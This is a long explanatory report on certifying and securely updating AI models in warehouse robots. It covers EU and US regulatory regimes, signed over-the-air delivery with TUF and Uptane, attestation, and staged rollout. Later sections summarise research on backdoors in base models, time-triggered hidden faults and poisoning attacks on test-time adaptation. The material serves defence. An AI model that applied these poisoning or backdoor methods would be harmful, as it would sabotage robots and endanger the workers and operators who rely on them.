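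The recitals also focus on updates that a maker releases, not on a robot that rewrites its own adapter every week. Treating each of 260,000 adapters a year as a new product would make little sense. The more workable interpretation is that the maker assesses the learning rule and its limits, and adapters within those limits need no further assessment. No court has confirmed this interpretation. cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) notes that the guidance is not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. At that date, makers also had no officially recognised technical standard they could follow to be presumed compliant.

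Orrick reports that anyone who substantially modifies a product, including a customer, becomes its manufacturer for the purposes of the Act. A warehouse operator that retrains the grasping policy and resells the robots may therefore become responsible for the parts it changed.

The rules fit the hosted speech service less well. The Act covers remote processing that the maker, or another company on its behalf, develops, if the robot needs it to perform a function. Recital 12 excludes cloud services designed outside the maker's responsibility. When the speech company changes its model, the robot maker hasn't released an update, so nothing prompts a new assessment as version 4.3 would. The maker still has to notice the change, because its own risk assessment may now be wrong.

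The Act's product requirements generally do not apply to robots sold before 11 December 2027 unless someone substantially modifies them after that date. Switching on field learning in 2028 could therefore make the requirements apply to an older robot. According to Orrick, the maker would not have to bring the entire product into compliance in that case.

### The Machinery Regulation

The robot also falls under the EU's Machinery Regulation, which is due to apply from 20 January 2027. Recital 53 of the Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of connected machinery to comply with both laws. According to the recital, the same evidence may help with both, particularly on protecting a machine against corruption and keeping its control system reliable.

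Article 3 of the Machinery Regulation has its own test for a substantial modification. The maker must not have foreseen or planned the change, and the change must create a new hazard or increase an existing risk. It must also require new protective devices that alter the machine's safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong. The wireless patch meets none of these conditions. Version 4.3 would meet them if it unexpectedly swung the arm so widely that the maker had to connect a new light curtain, a set of beams that stops the machine when a person crosses them. If the update only added voice correction, it could be substantial under the Cyber Resilience Act but not under the Machinery Regulation.

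The Regulation has further requirements for machines with "self-evolving behaviour". Under Annex III, the maker's risk assessment must cover hazards from the evolution that the maker intends and can foresee when it sells the machine. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time. The maker must also enable a log of safety software versions uploaded after sale, covering five years from each upload.

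An outside body has to assess a machine-learning system with self-evolving behaviour if the system performs a safety function, such as stopping the arm when a person comes close. The robot maker therefore has a strong reason to keep safety functions out of the learning policy. If fixed software limits the arm's speed and force, the maker can let the adapter change how the robot grips a box but not how it reacts to a person. The weekly adapters clearly have self-evolving behaviour, but it is less clear whether the term includes a policy that stays frozen between the maker's updates.

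### The AI Act

Most of the AI Act's technical requirements apply only to high-risk systems. These include AI safety components in products that need outside assessment under certain other EU laws, so where the robot's safety functions sit can also affect whether the requirements apply.

The EU has postponed these requirements. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that a package of amendments, in force since 27 July, moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank, also describes fixed application dates in late 2027 or 2028.

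The maker should check how the amended text treats machinery. The Act's requirements apply directly to AI in some products, such as toys. For others, such as cars, lawmakers have to add similar requirements to the product laws. The original 2024 text grouped machinery with toys. If the amended text groups it with cars, the maker would have to look for its AI duties in the Machinery Regulation and the rules made under it.

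Article 15 requires makers of high-risk systems to control feedback loops if the systems continue to learn after deployment. In these loops, a system's biased output affects its later input. Suppose the picking robot passes awkward transparent packages to a worker and learns only from the picks it completes itself. It would get few examples of transparent packages, become worse at handling them and pass on even more. The maker could prevent this by also recording the worker's successful picks.

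The article also calls for measures, where appropriate, against poisoned training data and poisoned pre-trained components, which would include a backdoor in the public base model. Under Recital 51 of the Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk product that meets that Act's security requirements is deemed to meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers them. The product's risk assessment has to consider data poisoning and deliberately altered inputs.

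The AI Act deals with planned change more directly than the Cyber Resilience Act does. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn are not substantial modifications if the maker determined them at the time of the first conformity assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The robot maker could use this rule for the weekly adapters if it had included field learning in its original assessment. The rule would not cover robots that the maker assessed with fixed weights and now wants to switch to learning.

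The Act leaves open how precise the advance description must be. A description such as "The adapter may change weekly" is almost certainly too vague, and the maker could not list every possible adapter. The maker could instead specify the kinds of data the robot may use, the maximum change to the weights and the tests that each adapter must pass. According to CERRE, the EU's AI Office is still working on guidelines for substantial modification, which may settle how much detail is enough.

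### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed system of advance approval, called a predetermined change control plan. Congress added it to the law in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI-enabled software in December 2024. The maker submits the plan as part of its application to sell the device, and the FDA reviews the two together. The guidance recommends three parts:

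1. **A description of the changes.** The maker lists the specific changes it expects to make. For a surgical robot, one might be retraining the model to recognise instruments from additional suppliers.
2. **A protocol for making them.** The maker sets out how it will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, with pass marks decided in advance.
3. **An assessment of their impact.** The maker compares the device with and without each change, weighs the benefits and risks, and considers how the changes could affect one another.

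Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can, without a new submission, release a change that follows it. If the retrained model misses a pass mark, the maker cannot release it under the plan. A change that the plan does not describe falls under the usual rules, which often require a new submission if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The plan must also keep the device within its intended use, so a maker could not use it to turn a robot that passes instruments into one that makes incisions.

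A patch that only strengthens cybersecurity usually needs no new FDA submission, whether or not the device has a plan for changes authorised in advance. These plans best suit changes like retraining on new instruments. A new voice feature would need its own entry in the plan, and the FDA might consider it too large a change to authorise in advance.

Under the guidance, a plan can propose changes to every device on the market or local changes for a particular hospital or patient, and it must state whether the changes happen automatically. A maker could therefore propose that devices learn in the field, but would have to explain how it will test a version that exists on only one device. By mid-2025, the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had more than 1,200 entries, and only a small minority had an authorised plan. There is still little experience with local, automatic learning from which to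 judge the system.

### Software versions in vehicles

In countries that apply the UN vehicle rules, an authority approves a type of vehicle before the manufacturer sells it. UN Regulation No. 156 requires the manufacturer to have a software update management system, which is a set of documented procedures for identifying every software version, checking which vehicles can take an update, and working out whether the update affects an approved feature. An authority audits these procedures and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years.

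The Regulation also provides for an identification number, the RXSWIN, for the software behind each approved feature. The X stands for the number of the UN regulation that covers the feature, so the RXSWIN for steering software under Regulation No. 79 begins with R79. Inspectors can read the RXSWIN from the vehicle and compare it with the approval records. The manufacturer must change it when a software change leads to an extended or new approval.

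A patch to a car's wireless software would normally not affect the approved features, so the manufacturer would record its assessment and release the update. But if a retrained steering model could alter the results of the approval tests, the manufacturer would have to ask the authority whether it needs to extend the approval or obtain a new one.

Field learning fits this arrangement badly because the scheme assumes that many vehicles run the same approved version. If each car tuned its own steering adapter, two cars could show the same number and steer differently. Changing the number every week would not help, because each new number would need approval.

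### Voluntary guidance in the United States

The US has no general system for approving the cybersecurity of warehouse robots, but NIST publishes voluntary guidance. *Foundational Cybersecurity Activities for IoT Product Manufacturers* (Fagan, Megas and colleagues, 2026) recommends nine activities for makers of connected products, six mainly before sale and three mainly after. The April report replaces a 2020 edition. Its goal is products that customers can keep secure, because a maker cannot guarantee security on a network it doesn't control.

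One question in the report is whether the product will contain AI-based components and, if so, what transparency or safeguards are appropriate. The report explains that customers who rely on a product for critical work can control the risks better if they know which features use AI. It doesn't set a threshold at which a changed model becomes a new product.

The report's advice on communication is more useful for the three changes. For each update, the maker should consider telling customers the reason for it and whether installing it could affect their settings. For version 4.3, the notice should mention that the robot now listens during picks. For field learning, a maker answering the report's questions about data and control would disclose what each robot records, who can see it and who can alter the robot remotely. Makers should also consider giving customers notice, for example six months,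 before support ends.

*IoT Product Cybersecurity Guidelines for the Federal Government* (Fagan, Megas and colleagues, 2026) addresses the buyer's side. This June draft, open for comment until 24 August, moves the focus from individual devices to whole products, including their cloud services. One example is a voice-activated printer that, like the picking robot, sends speech to the cloud for processing. The draft advises agencies to update their risk assessment when they add such a product to a system. It covers new products, so an agency that buys picking robots should require notice of later changes to their AI models in the purchase contract.

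NIST held a workshop on 31 March and 1 April 2026 to inform that draft, and Fagan, Marron and Cuthill (2026) summarised the workshop in IR 8618. In the speakers' slides, collected in NIST's *Colloquium on Cybersecurity for IoT* (2026), Kat Megas of NIST listed the use of AI in connected products as a possible source of new risk, and AI-enabled attacks as a reason to rethink defences. Nick Allott of the company NquiringMinds presented TAIBOM, the signed records that Safronov and colleagues propose for models and datasets. He described AI agents as harder to identify than devices, because an agent's behaviour changes quickly and depends on who it acts for, what it has been asked to do and which outside tools it uses. Connor Walsh of Siemens Healthineers, a medical device maker, called for patching methods that work in a running hospital. The slides don't propose a rule for when a changed AI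 component needs new approval.

### Approving versions or approving a range

These regimes combine two approaches. An assessor can examine each version before release, or approve a range of changes in advance along with the tests each change must pass.

Approving each version means the assessor examines the actual model the robots will run, after any retraining and quantisation. It also makes responsibility clear, since anyone can compare the hash on a robot with the hash in the approval.

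The main disadvantage is delay. Suppose an outside body needs six weeks to review each version and the robot maker retrains the policy every month. Reviewing one year's 12 versions would take 72 weeks, so the queue would grow every year. The maker would probably respond by releasing fewer, larger updates, which are harder to assess and leave known faults in place for longer. Outside review of every version is impossible for weekly adapters on 5,000 robots.

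Approving a range of changes in advance avoids a queue of approval requests and makes the maker think about limits before it has a finished model to defend. It also suits robots that differ from one another, because the assessor approves the rule that produces their adapters. But the approval is only as good as the tests in the plan, which could miss a dangerous new fault or a backdoor in a later version.

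Small permitted changes can also add up. Suppose a plan allows each monthly version to be one percentage point worse than the one before. A policy that starts at 95% success could fall to 83% after a year without breaking the rule. The plan should therefore compare every new version with the version the assessor originally examined, and set a separate limit for dangerous failures.

An attacker may also be able to manipulate an adapter without exceeding the plan's limits. For example, someone could repeatedly place misleading items in front of a robot to push its adapter towards those limits. The limits therefore have to be tight enough that even the worst permitted adapter is safe, and the maker should test adapters deliberately pushed to the limits as well as typical ones.

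For the picking robots, advance approval is reasonable for retraining on new packaging, where the task and inputs stay the same and the maker can test one file for the whole fleet. A feature that gives people a new way to influence the robot should have its own assessment. Advance approval is hardest to justify for field learning, since nobody can examine the adapters beforehand, but reviewing them one at a time is not realistic. The maker should seek advance approval for field learning only if the adapters cannot affect the force limit, the emergency stop or the permitted movement space.

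## Delivering model updates to devices

Version 4.3 of the grasping policy has passed its tests, and the robot maker must now send it to 5,000 robots in 40 warehouses. An attacker on a warehouse network, or inside the maker's update server, could try to replace the new policy, withhold it, or send an older version with a known flaw. Two open designs address these attacks. The Update Framework (TUF) covers software updates in general, and Uptane adapts it to cars and other ground vehicles.

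### An update in nine steps

An over-the-air update is new software or model weights that a maker sends to a product through a network. For version 4.3, the steps would be:

1. Build. The maker quantises and compiles the policy for each of its two robot computers, and records the hashes of the files that passed the release tests. It can also have every person or program in the build sign a record of the files they received and produced, as the in-toto framework does. An intruder who swapped a file between two build steps would then leave a mismatch in the records.
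2. Sign. Staff sign a short list with each file's name, size, hash and version. This stops an arbitrary software attack, in which an attacker supplies a file of their own, because the attacker cannot sign a list that includes it.
3. Publish. The maker copies the files and the signed list to its update server. An intruder there can delete the update, but robots will reject an altered one.
4. Download. The robot fetches the list, then the file, and stops at the size in the list. This defeats an endless data attack, in which a server keeps sending data until the robot's storage is full.
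5. Verify. The robot checks the signature, the hash and the type of computer the file is for. It also refuses any version older than its own, which stops a rollback attack, where the attacker sends a genuine old release to bring back a flaw.
6. Install beside the old version. The robot writes version 4.3 to a spare storage area while 4.2 keeps working. An attacker who cuts the power halfway through cannot leave it without a working model.
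7. Restart. Once the arm is parked, the robot restarts and checks each file again as it loads. This catches a file that someone altered on the robot after step 5.
8. Confirm. The robot runs the new policy on stored camera images with known results, makes a few test movements, and reports its version to the maker. If a robot never reports, someone may be blocking its updates.
9. Revert. If the robot fails to start or fails its self-test, it returns to 4.2. A sabotaged update then costs a few minutes of work instead of putting the robot out of service.

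Step 9 conflicts with the rule against older versions. If version 4.2 has a security flaw, an attacker could keep the robot on it by blocking the test movements. The robot should therefore report every failed update and refuse to return to 4.2 once it has confirmed 4.3.

The maker may also want to go back to an older policy, perhaps because version 4.3 starts dropping boxes in its third week. Uptane handles this with a release counter, a number that staff sign along with each file. Robots refuse a file with a lower counter than the one they have, so the maker has to sign the old policy again with a higher counter. Uptane's deployment guide calls this cumbersome but recommends it over leaving the counter unchanged, which would let an intruder on the update server reinstall any old version.

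### Splitting the signing keys

Work on TUF began in late 2009. It built on research by Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel, who had found security flaws in all the popular package managers, the programs that install software on Linux computers.

In a simple update system, one key signs everything, so anyone who steals it can sign any update. TUF divides the signing among four roles and can require several keys for each. The key counts below are examples from Uptane's guide.

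| Role | What it signs | Keys needed | What a thief with one key could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys that robots trust for each role | 5 of 8, offline | Nothing without four more |
| Targets | The name, size and hash of each file | 3 of 4, offline | Nothing without two more |
| Snapshot | The current version number of every targets list | 1 of 2, usually online | Nothing without a timestamp key, if the timestamp includes the snapshot's hash |
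| Timestamp | The hash of the latest snapshot | 1 of 2, usually online | Hide new releases until the snapshot expires |

An offline key, such as one on a device in a safe, can't be reached from the update server. The snapshot and timestamp keys usually have to be online because a program signs with them automatically, so an intruder in the server would probably get both. The intruder could then attempt a mix-and-match attack, offering robots files that the maker never released together, such as new detector settings with an old policy. Robots limit this attack by refusing anything older than what they have already seen. The intruder still couldn't add a new file, because that takes three targets keys.

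If a maker loses five root keys to attackers, TUF's specification advises it to assume that the attackers have taken over the affected machines, and warns that safe recovery is nearly impossible.

Version counters and expiry dates deal with different kinds of replay. Suppose an attacker saved the signed files of version 4.1, which has a known flaw. Their signature is still valid, but a robot running 4.2 refuses them because their version number is lower. The attacker could instead keep sending the robot today's signed list of files, so that it never receives notice of 4.3. The counter doesn't catch this because the version number hasn't gone down. TUF addresses this freeze attack by putting an expiry date on every signed list. If the timestamp is valid for one day, the robot can detect within a day that something is wrong. It may still be unable to get the update, since whoever controls the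 network can block it.

An attacker with a stolen online key could also sign a list with a very high version number, which would make robots reject every genuine list as old. When the maker replaces the stolen key, robots delete their stored timestamp and snapshot lists and start counting versions again.

Because timestamps expire, the maker has to sign a new one every day, even when nothing has changed. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* describes this regular re-signing as by far the most controversial part of the design, because it addresses a narrow threat. The threat is realistic for the picking robots, which rely on networks that 40 customers control. Letting timestamps last a week would reduce the chance of false alarms, but an attacker could then hide a security patch for up to a week.

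A sound design also needs correct code. Cybersecurity Help's *#VU65785* describes a Go implementation of TUF that checked for rollbacks incorrectly for every role except root. A remote attacker could have made devices install older software. The robot maker should therefore test whether its own robots accept a replayed old release.

### Uptane's two repositories

According to NYU Secure Systems Lab's *Uptane V.2.0.0* (2022), Cappos also helped develop Uptane, now a Linux Foundation project. A car contains many small computers, and two cars of the same model may need different files. Choosing files for each car requires an automated server with online keys, which are the easiest to steal.

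Uptane uses two servers. The Image repository holds every approved file, and staff sign its list of files with offline keys. The Director is an automated server that decides which files each vehicle should install and lists them. The vehicle's main computer installs a file only if both lists give the same size and hash.

For the picking robots, the Image repository would hold the two files for version 4.3, and the Director would specify which one each robot installs. An intruder who took over the Director could choose only among genuine files. Release counters would rule out old ones, and a hardware identifier in the signed list would stop the intruder from sending a newer robot the file for the older computer.

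This protection depends on the device checking both lists. Uptane lets very small computers check only the Director's signature, so an intruder with the Director's key could install malicious software on them. The robot's main computer can easily do the full check, but its motor controllers may not be able to.

Recovery is expensive even when the design works. After a break-in at the Director, Uptane's guide recommends replacing the keys and considering a manual update and safety inspection of every vehicle. For the robot maker, a manual update would mean sending technicians to 40 warehouses.

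Uptane does not cover attacks that happen before signing, such as malware inside an approved package, so a backdoor from the public base model would still reach every robot.

### Shared keys in Unitree robots

The Chinese company Unitree advertises continuous over-the-air updates for its G1 humanoid robot. For *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) took a G1 apart and found that fixed keys protected its configuration files. *Cybersecurity AI*, a shorter account by Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), adds that the outer layer of encryption used the same key on several G1s, so anyone who recovers the key from one of them can remove that layer on the others. The researchers only partly worked out the inner layer.

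The researchers also found that the method used for the outer layer hides a file's contents but doesn't let the robot detect whether someone has changed them. The robot's update service used the same kind of connection to Unitree's servers as its regular status reports. The researchers listed tampering with updates as a possible attack but did not demonstrate it. They rated the G1's security as the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot. Their comparison table lists it as having no built-in secrets, which contradicts their finding about the shared key.

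*CVE-2026-1442* (2026), a February 2026 vulnerability record from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reports that attackers can obtain the key material used to encrypt Unitree's firmware updates. They could then alter an update, and a robot such as the Go2 would accept it as genuine. The flaw appeared to affect every model Unitree was selling on 26 February, and it has a severity score of 7.8 out of 10.

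Someone could prepare a firmware file that the robot would accept, but the record adds that there was "no publicly-documented mechanism" at the time for inserting a poisoned update without the owner's knowledge. Separate Bluetooth flaws in Unitree's robots could give an attacker access to the robots.

Neither analysis examined model files, but altered firmware could load any model the attacker chose. The underlying mistake is using encryption in place of a signature. Every robot has to hold the secret key to decrypt updates, so taking one apart can reveal it. If robots checked signatures instead, they would need only the public key, and taking one apart would not reveal the signing key.

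### Proving which model a robot is running

After the update, the maker needs to know which robots are running version 4.3. Under Uptane, each computer in a vehicle sends a signed report with the name, size and hash of its installed file, the latest time it could verify, and any attack it detected. The report also contains a number that changes with every update cycle, so an attacker cannot pass off an old report as current.

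An intruder who controls the robot's software and its signing key can fake this report, as Uptane's guide acknowledges.

Attestation backed by hardware makes this much harder. The robot contains a security chip with a signing key that software cannot read. As the robot starts, each program computes the hash of the next one and sends the hash to the chip before running that program. The chip adds each hash to a record that software cannot erase without a restart. The maker's server then sends the robot a random number, and the chip signs the number together with the record. The server checks the signature and compares the record with the expected values for 4.3. If an intruder has replaced the loading software, the chip records the replacement's hash before the replacement runs, so the replacement cannot hide itself from the server.

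The chip's record has to include the model as well. A robot that records only its operating system could start correctly and then load a different policy without the record showing it. The loading software should compute the hash of each model file, adapter and settings file and send it to the chip before using the file.

Checking the hash at installation shows that the stored file was correct then, but someone with access to the robot could change it a month later. Checking it again each time the model loads catches that change. The robot should read the file into memory, check that copy and run it, because an attacker could swap the file between a check on disk and a second read. At 500 MB/s, checking the 1.5 GB policy takes three seconds per start. This check does not detect changes made to the weights in memory while the robot is working.

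Attestation can also support the log of weekly adapters. The maker can compare the adapter a robot loads with the last one saved, and a match shows that nobody has swapped the adapter since then.

### Large files, adapters and robots that are offline

An average warehouse has 125 robots. If each downloads the 1.5 GB policy separately, the site must download about 190 GB, which takes more than four hours on a 100-megabit connection. If one computer at the site downloads a copy and passes it on to the robots, the download takes only two minutes. The maker does not have to trust that computer, because every robot checks the signed list and the hash itself. A large file also gives an attacker more opportunity to slow the transfer drastically without causing an error. Uptane has devices measure the download speed and report an unusually slow one.

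The maker could reduce the download by sending only the difference between versions, which Uptane calls a delta image. This works well for program code, where an update may change only a few functions, but retraining can change almost every weight slightly. Rounding to 4 bits may still leave many of the stored values unchanged, so the maker would have to measure the saving. Sending the change as a 20-megabyte adapter would make the download 75 times smaller, but the maker would have to test it together with each robot's own adapter.

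If the Director computes the differences between versions on request, they have no offline signature from the Image repository, so Uptane's guide describes preparing likely ones in advance and storing them there. With either method, the robot should also rebuild the complete file and compare its hash with the one that staff signed. This would catch a malicious difference, and also a correct one that the robot applied to the wrong starting version.

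Version 4.3 also makes all 5,000 site adapters obsolete, because each robot trained its adapter on 4.2. If the two policies have the same internal layout, the software can combine 4.3 with an old adapter without reporting an error, and the arm may move wrongly. Each adapter should carry the hash of the policy it was trained on, and the software should refuse to load it with any other policy. The robot can start 4.3 without an adapter or train a new one from stored picks. It should keep the old adapter and the old policy, because it will need both if it reverts to 4.2.

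The robot has to change three things at the same time: the policy, its settings and the software that loads it. Uptane doesn't guarantee this, because a car has several computers that can fail independently. One computer runs everything on a picking robot, so the maker can put the files in one bundle and have the robot switch to the new set at the restart only if every file has passed its check.

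Some robots will miss updates because they are in storage or at a site with no connection. By the time one reconnects, the maker may have replaced the root keys several times. Under TUF, the robot downloads each missed root file in order and accepts it only if it has enough signatures from both the previous keys and the new ones. The maker must therefore keep every old root file available for as long as it supports the robots.

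A robot that has been off for months may also have the wrong time. It rejects valid lists as expired if its clock is too far ahead, and may accept expired ones if its clock is too far behind. Uptane requires a secure source of time and advises against civilian GPS because attackers can fake the signal.

For a site with no connection, a technician can bring the update on a USB drive. The update program described in Foundries.io's *Customizing Over The Air Updates* can take its signed lists from an offline bundle. But if timestamps expire after a day, a drive prepared on Monday is useless by Wednesday. The maker could sign longer-lasting timestamps for these sites, though a stolen drive would then also work for longer. The robot should keep working if a list expires, and only refuse to install the update.

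### Staged rollout

Uptane's guide recommends trying an update on vehicles set aside for testing before releasing it to the whole fleet. A staged rollout extends this by releasing the update to a small group of working robots first, then to more if no fault appears.

Suppose version 4.3 has a fault that the release tests missed, and it occurs on average once in 500 robot-days (a robot-day is one robot working for one day). The chance that it appears at least once in *n* robot-days is 1 − (499/500)ⁿ.

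| Stage | Robot-days | Chance of seeing the fault | Average number of faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 robots for 3 days | 150 | 26% | 0.3 |
| 500 robots for 3 days | 1,500 | 95% | 3 |
| All 5,000 robots for 1 day | 5,000 | More than 99.9% | 10 |

The first stage would probably miss this fault. It is meant to find common faults, and would almost certainly reveal one that occurs every 10 robot-days. The second stage is large enough to find the rarer fault while 4,500 robots are still running version 4.2. Testing the update on 50 robots for 30 days would give the same 95% chance of finding it, but the other robots would wait a month for the update.

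That delay matters most for security patches. Uptane's standard notes that attackers can compare an update with the previous version to find the flaw it fixes. Once the first 50 robots have the wireless patch, an attacker who obtains a copy could use the flaw against the other 4,950. For a patch that doesn't change the models, the maker might shorten the stages to a few hours and accept a greater risk of missing a fault.

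The calculation assumes that robots report the fault and that the early group resembles the rest of the fleet. If all 50 robots are in one warehouse, the maker learns little about how the update works with the shelves and lighting in the other 39. The maker should choose robots from every site and both computer generations. It should also compare them with robots still running 4.2, so that it doesn't blame the update for an existing problem.

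The calculation also assumes that the fault is equally likely to appear every day. Suppose someone has hidden a fault in version 4.3's software that appears only on 1 December, and the rollout ends in mid-November. The chance of seeing it beforehand is zero, whether the early group has 50 robots or 500, and all 5,000 robots fail on 1 December. Signatures and attestation would not help, because every robot is running the file that the maker approved.

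The maker can look for such a fault by running test robots with their clocks set forward. This finds only triggers that depend on the clock, not a trigger object that an attacker puts in front of the robots on a chosen day. The maker can reduce the damage by keeping version 4.2 in the spare storage area while it has no known security flaw, and by preparing a signed rollback order in advance. Robots could then return to 4.2 with one restart. The fixed limits on speed and force apply whichever version is running.

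## Limiting what a single device learns in use

Version 4.3 is now on the robots, and each robot starts tuning a new adapter for its own site. This is an example of field learning, which is any change that a product makes to a model's weights, statistics or stored memory based on data from its use. The maker's release tests covered the policy it shipped, not the 5,000 variants the robots will make from it. Someone who cannot forge an update signature can still influence these variants, for example by visiting the warehouse and putting a box in front of a camera.

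### How much the robot may change

The maker's first decision is which parts of the model can change at all.

| What can change | What the robot gains | What a person nearby can influence | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Predictable behaviour, and release tests that still apply | What the robot does while a misleading object is in view | Remove the object |
| Input statistics | Quick adjustment to new lighting or a worn camera | The stored averages, and so every later prediction | Restore the saved averages |
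| An adapter | Better handling of the site's shelves and packaging | How the robot treats the items it learned from, and perhaps others | Load an earlier adapter or none |
| The whole model | The widest range of new skills | Potentially any behaviour of the model | Reload the approved model and lose all local learning |
| Stored memory or examples | New facts and habits without any training | What the software later retrieves and gives to the model | Delete the entry and everything built from it |

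A frozen model can still make mistakes. A confusing label might make the robot grasp a box badly, but the robot behaves normally again once the box is gone. With the other four options, the label can keep affecting the robot's behavior after the box is gone.

Updating fewer parameters does not always make a model safer. Cong, He and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, attacked four methods of adapting image classifiers. The easiest to attack was the one that retrained the network's entire feature extractor. But one of the largest drops in accuracy occurred in a model that adjusted less than 1% of its parameters, because all its predictions depended on them.

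An adapter is a sensible middle option for the grasping policy. A robot can store a year of weekly 20 MB adapters in about 1 GB, whereas weekly copies of the whole 1.5 GB policy would need 78 GB. Retraining the whole policy would also require the 16-bit copy, because small corrections disappear when the robot rounds the weights to 4 bits, and that copy does not fit on the robot's computer.

A robot can store memories without changing its model's weights. For example, it might keep notes such as "glass goes to bay 6" and add the relevant ones to each instruction it gives the policy. If the software saves a passer-by's remark as a note, the robot may act on it weeks later, even though every model file still has the correct hash. Deleting the note is easy, but the maker also has to remove any summary based on it and any picks the robot made while following it and then learned from.

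Each note in a device's memory should carry its author, date and expiry date. Only site managers with a login should be able to add standing instructions, and no note should be able to change a force limit or open a restricted area. These precautions come from reasoning about how memory works, not from measurements. The survey by Liu and colleagues found few attacks on memory, so there is little evidence about how well any defence works.

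### Test-time adaptation and the running average

One common method of test-time adaptation, in which a model adjusts itself as it works, updates input statistics. Many image-recognition networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which subtract an average from their input signals and divide by the signals' usual spread. This keeps the values in the range that later layers were trained on. If the warehouse lights dim, the signals shift and the averages from training no longer match them.

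The model can correct this with a running average:

new average = (1 − r) × old average + r × average of the current input

The update rate r determines how quickly the stored average moves. Suppose the stored average is 100 and the dim aisle produces inputs that average 60. With r = 0.1, the stored average is 96 after one step and 92.4 after two. After n steps it has moved 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ of the way to 60, so after ten steps it has moved 65% of the way, to about 74. The stored spread updates by the same rule.

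A person who shifts the input for ten steps moves the average as far as a real change in lighting would. Ten normal inputs then remove 65% of the change in the average.

DUA, one of the methods Cong and colleagues tested, updates its average at a rate that starts near 0.1 and falls towards a floor of 0.005. With their settings, the first ten steps move the average about 55% of the way to a constant new value, while ten steps at the floor move it only 5%. A robot is therefore most exposed just after it is installed or reset. Even at the floor, an attacker could move the average 92% of the way with 500 inputs.

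Other methods discard the old average and use only the latest batch of images. TENT does this and adjusts a few weights to make the model's predictions more confident. It does so without correct labels, so the model can also become more confident in wrong predictions.

Preventing a device from learning also has a drawback, which Cong and colleagues measured with a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Before the test, the adapted model had processed 40 batches of 200 unpoisoned images with the same kind of disturbance as the test images.

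| Test images | Frozen model | After adapting with TENT |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93.0% | 92.1% |
| Glass blur | 58.1% | 68.3% |
| Fog | 64.8% | 85.4% |
| Altered contrast | 19.2% | 84.3% |

Adaptation lowered accuracy by almost one percentage point on familiar images and raised it by up to 65 points on unfamiliar ones. Better training before deployment can provide some of the same benefit. Another network in the study, which had also learned to recognise how far an image was rotated, scored 83.6% on the altered-contrast images without adapting. It scored only 71.4% on foggy images, well below the adapted model.

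When Cong and colleagues adapted a model to one disturbance and tested it on another, the effect on accuracy was unpredictable, with gains in some cases and losses in others. A robot that has adjusted to a dim aisle may therefore perform worse when it returns to a bright loading dock.

### Attacks on test-time adaptation

When a model adapts to a batch, each image can affect the predictions for the others. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) exploited this with the Distribution Invading Attack, in which the attacker adds a few prepared images to a batch and the model then misclassifies someone else's unaltered image. TePA, by Cong and colleagues, aims to reduce a model's accuracy in general. The TePA attacker cannot see the model's weights or outputs, but knows its adaptation method and has data similar to its original training data.

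The tests used CIFAR-10, the similar CIFAR-100 with 100 classes, and ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. The "-C" versions add noise, blur or weather effects to the images.

| Attack | Test | Malicious images | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution Invading, one chosen image | ImageNet-C, six methods | 10 of 200 (5%) | Attacker's chosen wrong label in 93–99% of trials |
| Same | CIFAR-10-C, six methods | 10 of 200 (5%) | 23–26% of trials |
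| Same | CIFAR-10-C, six methods | 40 of 200 (20%) | 83–93% of trials |
| Distribution Invading, all other images | ImageNet-C, three methods | 20 of 200 (10%) | Accuracy fell from 52–57% to 21–30% |
| TePA | CIFAR-100, statistics only | 10 in succession | Accuracy fell from 76.2% to 41.8% |
| TePA | CIFAR-10, TENT | About 20% of the stream | Accuracy fell by 2.9 to 11.6 points, depending on the disturbance |

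Monitoring overall accuracy would not reliably reveal the Distribution Invading Attack. One version succeeded against the chosen image more than 75% of the time, while accuracy on the rest of the batch fell by only about two percentage points. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) describes a later attack designed to make the model misclassify only the intended image while keeping the mix of predictions natural-looking. An alarm triggered by a sudden excess of one prediction could miss it.

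The ten-image attack in TePA needed no copy of the model, because images with added random noise were enough. A failing camera might therefore do similar damage without an attacker.

Giving a model clean data before the attack provided only limited protection against TePA. In a model that retrained its feature extractor, 5,000 clean images raised accuracy by 8.5 points, but 100 poisoned images then lowered it by 22.6 points.

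The damage was reversible, however, so an attacker who wants a lasting effect on such a model has to keep interfering. On blurred images, the statistics-only model returned to about 66% accuracy after 500 clean images, whether the attacker had sent 50 poisoned images or 500. When the 500 clean images came before 500 poisoned ones, accuracy ended at 44.4%.

### What an attacker in a warehouse could do

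These attacks rest on assumptions that fit a warehouse robot to different degrees.

| Assumption | Who made it | For the picking robot |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker knows the current weights | Wu and colleagues | Unlikely without control of the robot, which would allow a direct change to the weights |
| The attacker can see the other images in the batch | Wu and colleagues | Unlikely, except for an insider with access to the camera feed |
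| The attacker has similar training data | Cong and colleagues | Plausible, since the maker started from a public model |
| The attacker can supply exact image files | Both | Difficult, because lighting and camera angle change what the robot records |
| The attacker can supply 5–20% of a batch | Wu and colleagues | Easy for a short time |

If the robot adapts to one image per second, an object in view for ten seconds supplies ten images, but an attacker would have difficulty controlling each pixel from across an aisle. A batch on one robot would contain only that robot's images, so the risk of one person's input affecting another's is lower than in a hosted service or a site computer that adapts one model for many devices.

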